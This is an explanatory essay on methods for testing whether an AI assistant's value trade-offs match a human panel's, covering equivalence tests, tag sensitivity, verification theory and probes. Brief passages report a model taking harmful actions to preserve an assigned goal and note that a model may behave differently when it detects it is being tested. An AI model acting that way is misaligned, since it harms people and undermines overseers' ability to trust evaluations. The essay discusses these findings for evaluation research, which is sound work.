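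Four of the twelve models were outside the range, namely Kimi K2, Sonar Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2. Among twelve more physicians of the same kind, the cut-off would have flagged fewer than one on average.

#### What changed between versions

The paper's May 2026 abstract, under the title *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, reported that most models fell within the physicians' range but that some "significantly underweight patient autonomy". The later version emphasises the first finding and limits it to the variation observed in its own panel.

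The models' profiles are the same in both versions. The panel grew from 20 physicians to 25, with 17 of the original members and eight new ones, and the pooled share for autonomy changed only slightly, from 44.4% to 43.7%. The number of outliers rose from three to four. In the earlier version, 4.96% of the physicians' distances were at least as large as Kimi K2's, and Chandak and colleagues treated the model as borderline. With the new panel the figure was 4.47%, and they counted the model as an outlier. So the evidence that some models differ from physicians didn't weaken, but the later version states the claim more cautiously.

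The more cautious wording suits the test better, because the test measures the overall distance across four values and doesn't test autonomy separately. All four outliers give autonomy a smaller share than any physician does (the lowest physician share is 17%), but so do Llama 4 Maverick and GLM 4.6, which are within the range.

The distance also doesn't show whether a model gives a value more or less weight than physicians do. One physician gives autonomy 79% of the total weight and is about 0.14 from the pooled profile. Claude Opus 4.5 gives it 21% and is 0.13 away. Physicians who give autonomy unusually high weight therefore widen the range of distances used to judge models that give it unusually low weight. An evaluator concerned about Mrs Hale's independence should compare the model's weight on autonomy directly with the physicians' weights.

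#### Estimation error in the range

The range is also wider than the real differences between physicians, because each physician's profile rests on only fifty single answers. The standard error of the difference between two of a physician's weights is at least

1 / √(50 × 0.25 × 4) = 0.14

Here 50 is the number of answers, 0.25 is the largest possible variance of a yes-or-no answer, and 4 is the square of the largest value-difference score. The figure assumes that all 50 cases set the same two values fully against each other and that every decision is equally likely to go either way. Real cases contain less information, so the true error is larger.

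At VALUEPRISM's temperature of 0.262, even an error of 0.14 changes the ratio of the two shares by a factor of 1.7. About a third of the time, a physician who gave autonomy and doing good equal weight would appear to give one at least 1.7 times the share of the other.

Errors in estimating each nurse's weights make the range across nurses look wider than it is. Suppose the nurses' estimated shares for autonomy have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and the typical error in one nurse's estimate is 10 points. The variance of the estimates is the real variance plus the error variance, so the real standard deviation is √(12² − 10²), or about 6.6 points. The range that covers 95% of nurses shrinks from 24 points either side of the average to 13. An assistant 18 points below the average would be inside the first range but outside the second. An evaluator can estimate the error by fitting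 each nurse's weights twice, on separate halves of the cases, and measuring how far apart the two estimates are.

Chandak and colleagues tried a hierarchical model that makes this kind of correction by pulling imprecise estimates for individuals towards the group average, as mixed logit does. The physicians' range became narrower, and ten of the twelve models were more likely to be outside it than inside. The probability of being outside was above 97% for the four original outliers and between 88% and 94% for four others, including Claude Opus 4.5. It was below 50% only for Mistral Large (39%) and Gemini 3 Pro (3%).

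Another reason is that the hierarchical model moved the centre of the range, raising autonomy's share from 44% to 56%, further from every AI model's share. Part of that shift may come from the conversion formula, because disagreement among physicians shrinks pooled weights more than weights estimated person by person. Still, the finding that most AI models fall within the physicians' range depends on a method that leaves estimation error in the range. Under both methods, Gemini 3 Pro is close to the physicians and the four outliers are far from them.

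#### Different tags

The profiles also depend on the tags. Chandak and colleagues had physicians tag the cases again. For 38 of the 400 option-value pairs, most of the physicians rating the option chose a different tag from the original. When the researchers changed those 38 tags and refitted the weights to the same answers, the value with the largest share changed for six of the twelve models, and the full order of the four values stayed the same for only two.

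The ranking of models by distance was more stable, and only 7 of the 66 pairs swapped places. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were still closest to the physicians, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still furthest away. In another test, Chandak and colleagues randomly reset some of the non-neutral tags to neutral. Resetting 5% of these tags moved the shares by an average of 2.3 percentage points, and resetting 30% moved the shares by an average of 7.5 points.

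A claim such as "GPT-5.2 gives 68% of its weight to doing good" is therefore much less certain than the claim that its priorities differ from the physicians'. The finding that no model put autonomy first is uncertain for the same reason.

### Why a non-significant difference is not a match

A test can fail to find a difference because two things are alike or because there is too little data to tell them apart. The earlier version of the VALUEPRISM paper concluded that the twelve models were as diverse as the physicians, because the average distance between two models (0.092) was not significantly different from the average distance between two physicians (0.109). But the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.068 to 0.033, so the models could have been about 60% less diverse than the physicians or 30% more diverse. The physicians' figure also includes estimation error. In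 the later version, Chandak and colleagues caution that a null result doesn't establish equivalence.

Relying on non-significance also rewards weak studies. An evaluator who recruited five nurses instead of a hundred would find fewer significant differences, so the assistant would appear to match the nurses more closely.

An equivalence test reverses this by requiring the evaluator to show that any difference is small. For Mrs Hale's assistant, it would work like this:

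1. Before collecting any answers, fix a margin, the largest difference that would be acceptable. Suppose the assistant's exchange rate may be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the nurses'.
2. Estimate the ratio of the two exchange rates and its 90% confidence interval.
3. Call the rates equivalent only if the whole interval is inside the margin.

The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two tests at the 5% level, one for whether the ratio is above 0.8 and the other for whether it is below 1.25. The table shows the procedure applied to four invented assistants.

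| Assistant | Ratio to nurses' rate | 90% interval | Significantly different from 1? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.05 | 0.70 to 1.58 | No | Not shown |
| B | 1.05 | 0.92 to 1.20 | No | Yes |
| C | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 1.60 | 1.35 to 1.90 | Yes | No |

Assistants A and B have the same estimated exchange rate, and both would pass an ordinary test. Only B passes the equivalence test, because the data on A are compatible with an exchange rate more than 50% higher than the nurses'. Assistant C differs from the nurses, but by too little to matter under the chosen margin.

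The evaluator should choose the margin by working out how it would affect the advice. If an assistant has the nurses' wellbeing weight and an exchange rate within the margin, it will recommend staying 62% to 79% of the time in the milder case, where the nurses recommend it 70% of the time. In the harsher case, it will do so 36% to 57% of the time, compared with 45% for the nurses. With this margin, an assistant could pass even if as many as 12 people in 100 would get different advice from it than from the nurses. People can reasonably argue about whether that is too many, but they should do so before they know which assistants would pass.

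Showing equivalence also takes more data. With a hundred nurses and two cases, the 95% confidence interval for the nurses' own exchange rate was roughly 1.5 to 2.3, about as wide as the margin (1.45 to 2.26). The assistant could pass only if its estimated rate was very close to theirs, so the evaluator would need more nurses or more cases.

The intervals that Chandak and colleagues published allow a rough equivalence test of VALUEPRISM's models. A distance can't be negative, so a model passes if the upper limit of its interval is below the chosen margin. With a margin of 0.05, only Gemini 3 Pro would pass (upper limit 0.029). With a margin of 0.10, Mistral Large (0.066) would pass too, and the other ten would still fail. These margins are only illustrations, because researchers have to choose a proper margin before seeing the results. The intervals are also too narrow, because they account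 for the choice of physicians but not for errors in the tags or the choice of the fifty cases.

### How a high correlation can hide different weights

In diabetes care, researchers have a reference with published weights. Many people with diabetes wear a sensor that records their glucose throughout the day. To build the Glycemia Risk Index, 330 clinicians ranked 225 such records, and the weights in the index summarise their judgements. Williams, Rand and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes*, give the formula:

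index = 3.0 × very low + 2.4 × low + 1.6 × very high + 0.8 × high

Each term is the percentage of time spent in a given glucose range, and a higher index means greater risk. "Low" covers mild lows (54 to 69 mg/dL) and "high" mild highs (181 to 250 mg/dL). One percentage point of mild low glucose therefore counts as much as three points of mild high glucose, an exchange rate of 3.

In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) compared five commercial language models with this index. The models judged pairs of invented patients with type 1 diabetes from summaries of their glucose records, and the researchers used those judgements to rank the patients. Newer models' rankings correlated more strongly with the index than older models' did. But when the researchers varied the records systematically, some models weighed mild lows and mild highs differently from the index.

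Both findings can be true because a correlation depends mostly on whatever varies most. Zhao, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Association between glycemia risk index and carotid intima-media thickness*, studied 450 people with type 2 diabetes. The middle half of them spent 0% to 4% of the time below the target glucose range and 6% to 27% above it. In a group like this, time above the range accounts for most of the differences between records, so a model that weights highs sensibly will rank most people correctly regardless of how it weights lows.

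Suppose a model gives mild lows and mild highs the same weight of 0.8, so its exchange rate is 1 instead of 3. Suppose also that time in the mild low range has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, time in the mild high range has one of 12, and the two vary independently. If people differ only in these two ranges, the model's scores have a correlation of 0.96 with the index. Yet the model reverses the order of these two patients:

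| | Time mildly low | Time mildly high | Index | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 5% | 10% | 12 + 8 = 20 | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| Second patient | 1% | 18% | 2.4 + 14.4 = 16.8 | 0.8 + 14.4 = 15.2 |

According to the index, the first patient is at greater risk. The model would put the second patient first.

The same thing could happen with Mrs Hale's assistant. If the test cases range from a slight risk of bruising to likely death, but the patient's objection to moving is about equally strong in all of them, the assistant's answers will correlate well with the nurses' answers no matter how much weight it gives autonomy. The evaluator needs cases in which autonomy varies as much as wellbeing does.

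The index gives one set of weights for all 330 clinicians and doesn't show how much they differed, which limits its use as a reference standard. An evaluator can find that a model's exchange rate is 1 instead of 3, but can't tell from the formula how many clinicians would also have chosen 1.

A model can also estimate a risk accurately and still weigh it badly. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on the details of 768 women, asking whether each woman was at high or low risk of developing diabetes. The instructions stated how bad a missed case was compared with a false alarm, at ratios from 20 to 1 down to 1 to 20. The model should flag anyone whose risk is above about 5% (1 in 21) if a missed case is 20 times as bad, but only those whose risk is above about 95% if a false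 alarm is 20 times as bad.

Liu and colleagues could use the models' internal activity to rank a woman who developed diabetes as higher risk than one who didn't about 83% of the time, which is as well as standard statistical methods do. But the models often reacted to the size of the stated ratio regardless of which error it made worse. Four models were each tested with three phrasings of the instruction, and in only 2 of the 12 combinations did the model respond correctly both when one error was worse and when the other was. The models were older and had 7 to 70 billion parameters, so current systems may do better.

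An evaluator can run a similar check on Mrs Hale's assistant. In one version of her case, she says that losing her home would be ten times as bad as another fall, and in the other she says the reverse. Compared with when she says neither, the assistant should recommend staying at home more often in the first version and less often in the second. If she says twenty times instead of ten, both changes should be larger.

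## What a match does and does not establish

Evaluators could make several claims from comparing the assistant with the nurses, and some need much more evidence than others. In the table, "same weights" means that the exchange rates differ by no more than a margin chosen in advance.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The assistant gives the same answers as the panel on these cases. | Both sets of answers, compared case by case and with the human ceiling |
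| It has the same weights as the panel on these cases. | Weights that describe both sets of answers well, and an equivalence test on the exchange rates |
| It has the same weights on new cases. | Correct predictions of how both the assistant and the panel answer cases that played no part in the fitting |
| It has the same weights in use. | The advice it gives in ordinary conversations, with its deployed settings, checked again after each update |

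The claims become more ambitious from top to bottom, but a more ambitious claim can be true when a less ambitious one is false. An assistant can have the same exchange rate as the nurses and still give different answers because it is more decisive than they are. It can also give the same answers with a different exchange rate, if no case falls between the two rates.

A headline such as "the assistant shares nurses' values" makes the strongest claim, even if the evidence is a set of forced choices. *STONIC* (2026) examines when ratings, choices and generated text support the same claim about a model's values. It concludes that its data support claims about behaviour in a specific interface.

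### What a finite test can prove

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for the shortest test that could show whether a robot shares a person's values, and compared it to a driving test. For their main results, they assume that the robot always chooses the option with the highest total, a weighted sum of features that the person and the robot both recognise. The totals for Dana and Lewis were also weighted sums, with value-difference scores as the features.

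Under these assumptions, every choice rules out some weights. Here an assistant answers three versions of Mrs Hale's case.

| Autonomy gained by staying | Wellbeing lost by staying | Assistant's advice | What this shows about its exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stay | Above 1 |
| 1 | 2 | Move | Below 2 |
| 2 | 3 | Stay | Above 1.5 |

The top two answers put the rate between 1 and 2, and the bottom one narrows this to between 1.5 and 2. With more than two values, each answer rules out everything on one side of a flat boundary through the space of possible weights.

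Assistants with rates of 1.55 and 1.95 would both give these three answers, but they would disagree about a case in which staying gains 4 units of autonomy and loses 7 units of wellbeing. At a rate of 1.55, the autonomy is worth 6.2 units of wellbeing, so the assistant answers "move". At 1.95, it is worth 7.8, so the assistant answers "stay". Adding this case to the test would halve the range of possible rates again. Each further well-chosen case would also halve it, but no finite number of cases would reduce it to a single rate.

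A tester may not need to find one exact rate at which a system trades one value for another. Brown and colleagues count a robot as aligned in a particular environment if everything it might choose there is also best according to the person's weights. In one of their examples, a robot on a small island is rewarded for reaching a goal, loses a little for each ordinary square it crosses, and loses a lot for entering the water. To verify any robot that meets their assumptions, a tester needs only two comparisons, which check that the robot prefers the goal to more walking and more walking to the water. Robots with different weights can pass, and should, because they all take equally good routes.

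Checking a rate takes far fewer cases than estimating it. If the evaluator would accept any rate between 1.5 and 2.25, two cases are enough. The assistant should say "stay" when the choice is between 2 units of autonomy and 3 of wellbeing, and "move" when it is between 4 and 9.

Brown and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a tester can verify a robot's alignment exactly by asking for its weights, the value it puts on particular situations, or its preferences between courses of action. They also prove that two tests can verify approximate alignment across an unlimited range of environments that share the same possible situations and rewards. But the tester must design a whole environment for each of those tests and see everything the robot would do in it.

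The guarantee depends on the assumption of consistency. If the tester can only observe a robot's actions and assumes nothing about how it chooses them, no finite number of observations can verify exact alignment. An assistant that answers by tossing a coin will get all three answers in the table right one time in eight. A longer test makes a lucky pass less likely but cannot rule it out.

#### Where language models break the assumptions

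Language models don't always choose the option with the highest total. The decisive assistant described earlier has an exchange rate of 1.81, and chooses "stay" 93% of the time in the milder case and 35% in the harsher one. An evaluator who asks about each case once has only a 60% chance (0.93 × 0.65) of correctly placing its rate between 1 and 2. Repeating the questions reduces the error from random variation, but not from cycles among the values or from answers that depend on which option comes first.

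The assistant may also see different features in a case. If it reads the table's loss of 3 units of wellbeing as a loss of 2, its answer of "stay" shows only that its rate is above 1. Brown and colleagues call shared features their biggest assumption, but reply that the features can be very complex and that a test built on approximate features may still be useful.

People also depart from the theory, because they can't state their own weights exactly and their answers are inconsistent. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues built tests from the preferences of a simulated person, and the best tests, including one with only six questions, identified aligned and misaligned weights with 100% accuracy. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%. Using a panel of nurses adds another difficulty, because the nurses don't share a single set of weights.

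The theory also assumes that a model chooses in the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026) drops this assumption in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* and proves that if a model's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested, passing a finite test shows only that the model belongs to a class of models that behave alike on that test but may behave quite differently elsewhere.

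A model might, without any deception, have learned one way of answering neat two-option ethics questions and another way of answering worried people, and the test results wouldn't reveal the difference. Santos-Grueiro still sees a use for behavioural tests, which can find failures and establish limits on behaviour in the conditions tested. An evaluator can reduce the problem by disguising some cases as ordinary messages and checking whether the answers change.

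### Predicting answers to new cases

To support the claim about new cases, the evaluator should fit weights to some cases, write down predictions for others, and only then collect the answers. The easiest test is to hold back a random tenth of the cases. In a harder test, the evaluator predicts a different kind of decision, such as using weights fitted to Mrs Hale's choice of home to predict what the assistant tells an 80-year-old who wants to keep driving. The evaluator should make the same predictions for the nurses, because their weights may not carry over to the new decision either.

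A researcher who posts as Tim on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, tried both versions on language models. He used a public dataset of 43,960 questions, each designed to set two values against each other. The 3,302 values were taken from what the model Claude expresses in real conversations and range from "copyright respect" to "dramatic craft". An automated grader had scored how strongly each reply expressed the two values. Tim treated each question as a contest between its two values and fitted a Bradley–Terry model for each language model, with an extra term for questions worded to favour one of them.

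He then fitted the rankings to 90% of the questions and predicted the winners in the other 10%, repeating this with 50 random splits. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o3 | 62.6% |
| o4-mini | 62.4% |

A low figure could mean that a model's priorities change with the context, that its replies vary at random, or that the grader was unreliable. Asking the same questions again would show how much the replies vary at random.

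Tim also tested whether the rankings held in longer conversations. He used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI system converses with another and an automated grader scores the transcript. The test covered 20 pairs of values, with four conversations per pair, and four models whose rankings had predicted well. For each model, the higher-ranked value also tended to score higher in the conversations, though the link was weaker for GPT-4.1-mini.

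The size of the gap between two values may explain that exception. In GPT-4.1-mini's ranking, "dramatic craft" was 1.73 above "narrative restraint", which implies that it would win 85% of the time. In Grok-4's ranking the gap was 7.10, which implies more than 99.9%. Tim had chosen pairs with large differences, so the results provide little evidence about the close decisions that matter most in Mrs Hale's case. The rankings were also less reliable for comparing models, because they predicted which of two models would favour a value more strongly for only some pairs of models.

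The rankings didn't help predict refusals. Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to the values a model ranked highly, but this generally didn't make the model more likely to comply. He suggests that training has given the models something like firm rules about refusing, which override other values. If so, weights fitted to ordinary advice may fail without warning once a rule applies, for instance if Mrs Hale mentions that she has thought about ending her life.

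He describes the work as an interim note. It had no human participants, so although it shows that some models' priorities are stable enough to predict new answers, it doesn't show that those priorities match any person's.

Jaipersaud and Creager made a more demanding prediction for one model, Qwen2.5-32B. In their test cases, the model could preserve a goal it had been given only by doing something harmful. They had the model compare goals with each other to estimate each goal's importance, and harms with each other to estimate each harm's severity. Adding the two scales explained over half of the variation in the model's choices between preserving a goal and avoiding a harm, in combinations they had held back. This is good evidence for additive weights because the scales came from a different kind of question, though much of the variation remains unexplained.

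### From test answers to advice in use

A model's advice can change between a test and ordinary use while the ranking of the cases stays the same. When Jaipersaud and Creager embedded the same conflicts in a fictional story, the model refused to do harm more often, but the conflicts most likely to lead to harm were still mostly the same ones. The model took harmful actions more often when it acted through a software tool instead of replying in text, and less often when it had to discover the facts for itself.

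A shift like this would matter for Mrs Hale. Suppose an assistant matches the nurses exactly in the test, but in real conversations its log-odds of saying "stay" are 0.8 lower in every case. In the milder case it would then recommend staying 51% of the time instead of 70%, and in the harsher case 27% instead of 45%. The order of the cases would be unchanged, but an evaluator who fitted weights to the conversations would get an exchange rate of 1.05 instead of 1.81.

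Some results from forced choices do carry over to less restricted behavior. In one setting, Jaipersaud and Creager could almost perfectly predict the model's harmful actions from its earlier single-word choice. Chandak and colleagues repeated their clinical dilemmas without telling the models to choose, and about 99% of the replies still recommended one of the two options. But those models were still given both options in writing, and Mrs Hale's assistant would not be.

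Consistent results across two forms of a test are limited evidence of how a model weighs values. *Knowing But Not Doing* gave ten models a values questionnaire in English and Chinese, and each model's two sets of scores had a correlation of at least 0.954. This shows that the language of the questionnaire hardly affected the scores, but it doesn't show how the models would act.

To test the claim about use, the evaluator needs a sample of real conversations, used with people's consent. Independent readers tag what was at stake in each conversation and record what the assistant advised. Nurses can then advise on the same conversations. The main difficulty is that what people tell an assistant depends on what it asks, so its questions influence the case as well as the answer. If it never asks Mrs Hale how she feels about leaving her house, a nurse who reads the transcript won't know either.

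### Reading priorities from inside a model

Researchers have also begun to look for value priorities in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They usually train a probe, a simple formula that predicts something about the model's behaviour from those numbers.

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, asked whether probes for different value conflicts have a common structure. They wrote requests that set two values, such as privacy and autonomy, against each other, with an instruction saying which should take priority. Five open models answered, and another AI system scored how well each reply preserved each value. Che and Wu then found a direction in the activations that many conflicts shared, and gave each value a position along it. The difference between two values' positions gave them a probe for that pair, even if they had left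 the pair out of the training data.

Given one reply that respected the stated priority and one that broke it, the probes could tell which was which more often than the 50% expected from guessing, with averages for the five models between 69% and 81%. The probes worked best on conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy, and less well when two protective values, such as honesty and wellbeing, conflicted.

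A probe can also give warning of a model's decision before the model has written anything. When Che and Wu used some training data from the pair being tested, probes that read the activations at the end of the request scored 79% to 88%, compared with 68% to 70% for a text-only classifier. On requests with no stated priority, the probes scored 73% to 79% and the text classifier 47% to 54%. So the activations contained information about the coming decision that the classifier couldn't get from the wording.

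Che and Wu also changed one model's activations along these directions. This moved its replies towards one value or the other by an average of 43 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 3 points for random directions. The difference makes it more likely that the directions play some part in the decision, although strong changes also made the replies less coherent.

For Mrs Hale's assistant, a probe might flag replies that are about to override her wishes, even in conversations without two clear options. But it wouldn't provide a weight to compare with the nurses' weights. Che and Wu stress that their measure depends on the activations in each case and isn't a fixed priority for a value. They also used small models and requests they had written themselves. Because they relied on an AI judge, a probe might repeat the judge's mistakes. Evaluators outside the company that makes a closed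 model usually can't see its activations.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar method to two larger open models. It trains a probe to predict utilities fitted to a model's choices between tasks, then tests whether the probe works in other contexts and whether changing the model's activations changes its choices. As its title indicates, such preferences can depend on the character a model is playing, so evaluators should measure them with the system prompt used in deployment. Chandak and colleagues leave open whether models internally represent the four medical principles in a way that influences their decisions.

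### Should people's judgements be the standard?

Even a perfect match with the nurses would not show that the assistant gives good advice, because the nurses could be wrong. In the 1980s, staff in American nursing homes often tied frail residents to beds and chairs to prevent falls. If an assistant had objected, a panel of those staff might have judged that it gave too much weight to autonomy. More recently, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argued that if most of the people who label training data don't notice certain forms of discrimination, a system trained on their majority view will almost certainly cause harm.

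Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight, or in some cases a veto, to the people most directly affected, who also tend to know more about the harm. That would put older people on Mrs Hale's panel and perhaps let them overrule the nurses about restraints. It doesn't remove the problem, since affected people can also be wrong and someone has to decide who counts as affected. But critics of a majority have to give reasons, which is easier when the evaluator has published the panel's answers.

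The same paper raises a deeper objection, that preferences are not values. People form preferences from their reasons and values, and a preference alone doesn't show which ones. Measuring preferences may also fail to answer the evaluator's question. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, even if they don't think it should.

People may also be unable to compare some options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may think neither option is better without thinking that they are equally good. If forced to choose, they would still give an answer, and an evaluator could derive a weight from it. An evaluator can look for such cases by slightly improving one option, for example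 by adding a room with a better view. A person who thought the two options were equally good should now prefer the improved one. If they still can't say which is better, they may not have an exchange rate for that case.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an assistant with standards appropriate to its role, negotiated by the people it affects. They think that when a choice is hard, a good assistant helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is better. An assistant could match the nurses' recommendations perfectly and still fail this standard if it never helped Mrs Hale think the decision through.

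This is a good reason to ask panel members what an assistant should say to Mrs Hale, as well as what they would advise. It is a weaker reason to stop collecting judgements, because an assistant's role has conflicts of its own. A good assistant respects people's choices and also tries to keep them from harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people may not reach agreement, and suggest using standards that people would hypothetically agree to. Someone would still have to work out those standards, and people's judgements about concrete cases are an obvious place to start. The paper concludes that preferences can serve as proxies for values, though not as the target.

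The objection about scale is harder to answer. A model that falls within the range of individual physicians resembles one physician with firm opinions, but it may advise millions of people. Chandak and colleagues point out that patients can usually get another view by changing doctors or asking for a second opinion, or from discussion among the staff treating them. They see no comparable safeguard for an assistant that everyone uses by default.

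For example, an assistant with an exchange rate of 1.2 might be well within the nurses' range. When the choice is between 2 units of autonomy and 3 of wellbeing, about 66% of the nurses would say "stay". But if the assistant always follows its rate, it tells everyone to move. A nurse with the same rate would affect only her own patients. Being within the human range is therefore a sensible minimum for one adviser among many, but not enough for an assistant that replaces most of them.

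Chandak and colleagues discuss consulting several models with different priorities. This would cost more, and whoever chose the models and counted their votes would also be making a value judgement. Adapting the advice to each person's values would answer the objection more directly, but they regard it as an open question whether models can do this reliably.

Widespread use of AI systems could also change the people whose answers serve as the reference standard. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards a personal focus. If panel members regularly ask an assistant for advice, a close match in a few years might partly reflect a shift in their values towards the assistant's. Evaluators should keep dated copies of panels' answers and ask new members how much they use AI systems.

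The best argument for using human judgements despite all this is that an assistant that makes recommendations has to weigh values somehow. If nobody compares its weighting with people's, that weighting will be whatever the developer chose or training happened to produce. A comparison at least lets outsiders see how the two differ and ask for a justification.

Human judgements are also more useful for detecting that a system may be wrong than for certifying that it is right. If no nurse's rate is below 0.6 and the assistant's is 0.3, either the assistant's advice reflects something that all the nurses missed or it is advice that none of them would defend. The second is much more likely, and the developer should have to rule it out before Mrs Hale uses the assistant.

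### A checklist for claims of a match

Anyone who claims a match should answer the questions below, and readers should assume no more than the answers support. The examples are invented.

| Question | Example of a useful answer |
|---|---|
| Which claim is it? | The same exchange rate on these fifty cases; nothing yet about new cases or real use |
| Who was on the panel? | A hundred hospital nurses, with no older people or relatives |
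| What did the evaluator ask them? | What they would advise, as a forced choice between staying and moving |
| How consistent were they, and how divided? | 80% retest agreement; splits from 55–45 to 95–5 |
| How did the evaluator combine their answers? | Pooled weights, published with each person's anonymous answers |
| Who decided which values each option serves? | Three clinicians; the result holds with a second team's tags |
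| Which system did the evaluator test? | The June version, with its deployed system prompt and temperature, in both orders and both wordings |
| How large a difference would have counted as a failure? | A rate below 0.8 or above 1.25 times the nurses', fixed before the test |
| Where did the assistant differ most? | Cases involving dementia, where it favoured safety more than the nurses did |
| Did the weights predict anything new? | 81% of its answers to twenty unseen cases, when it repeats its own answers 90% of the time |
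| What happens when people use it? | Nurses are reviewing 200 conversations, with results due before release |
| Who says the panel is right? | Nobody; a patients' group has published its objections alongside the results |
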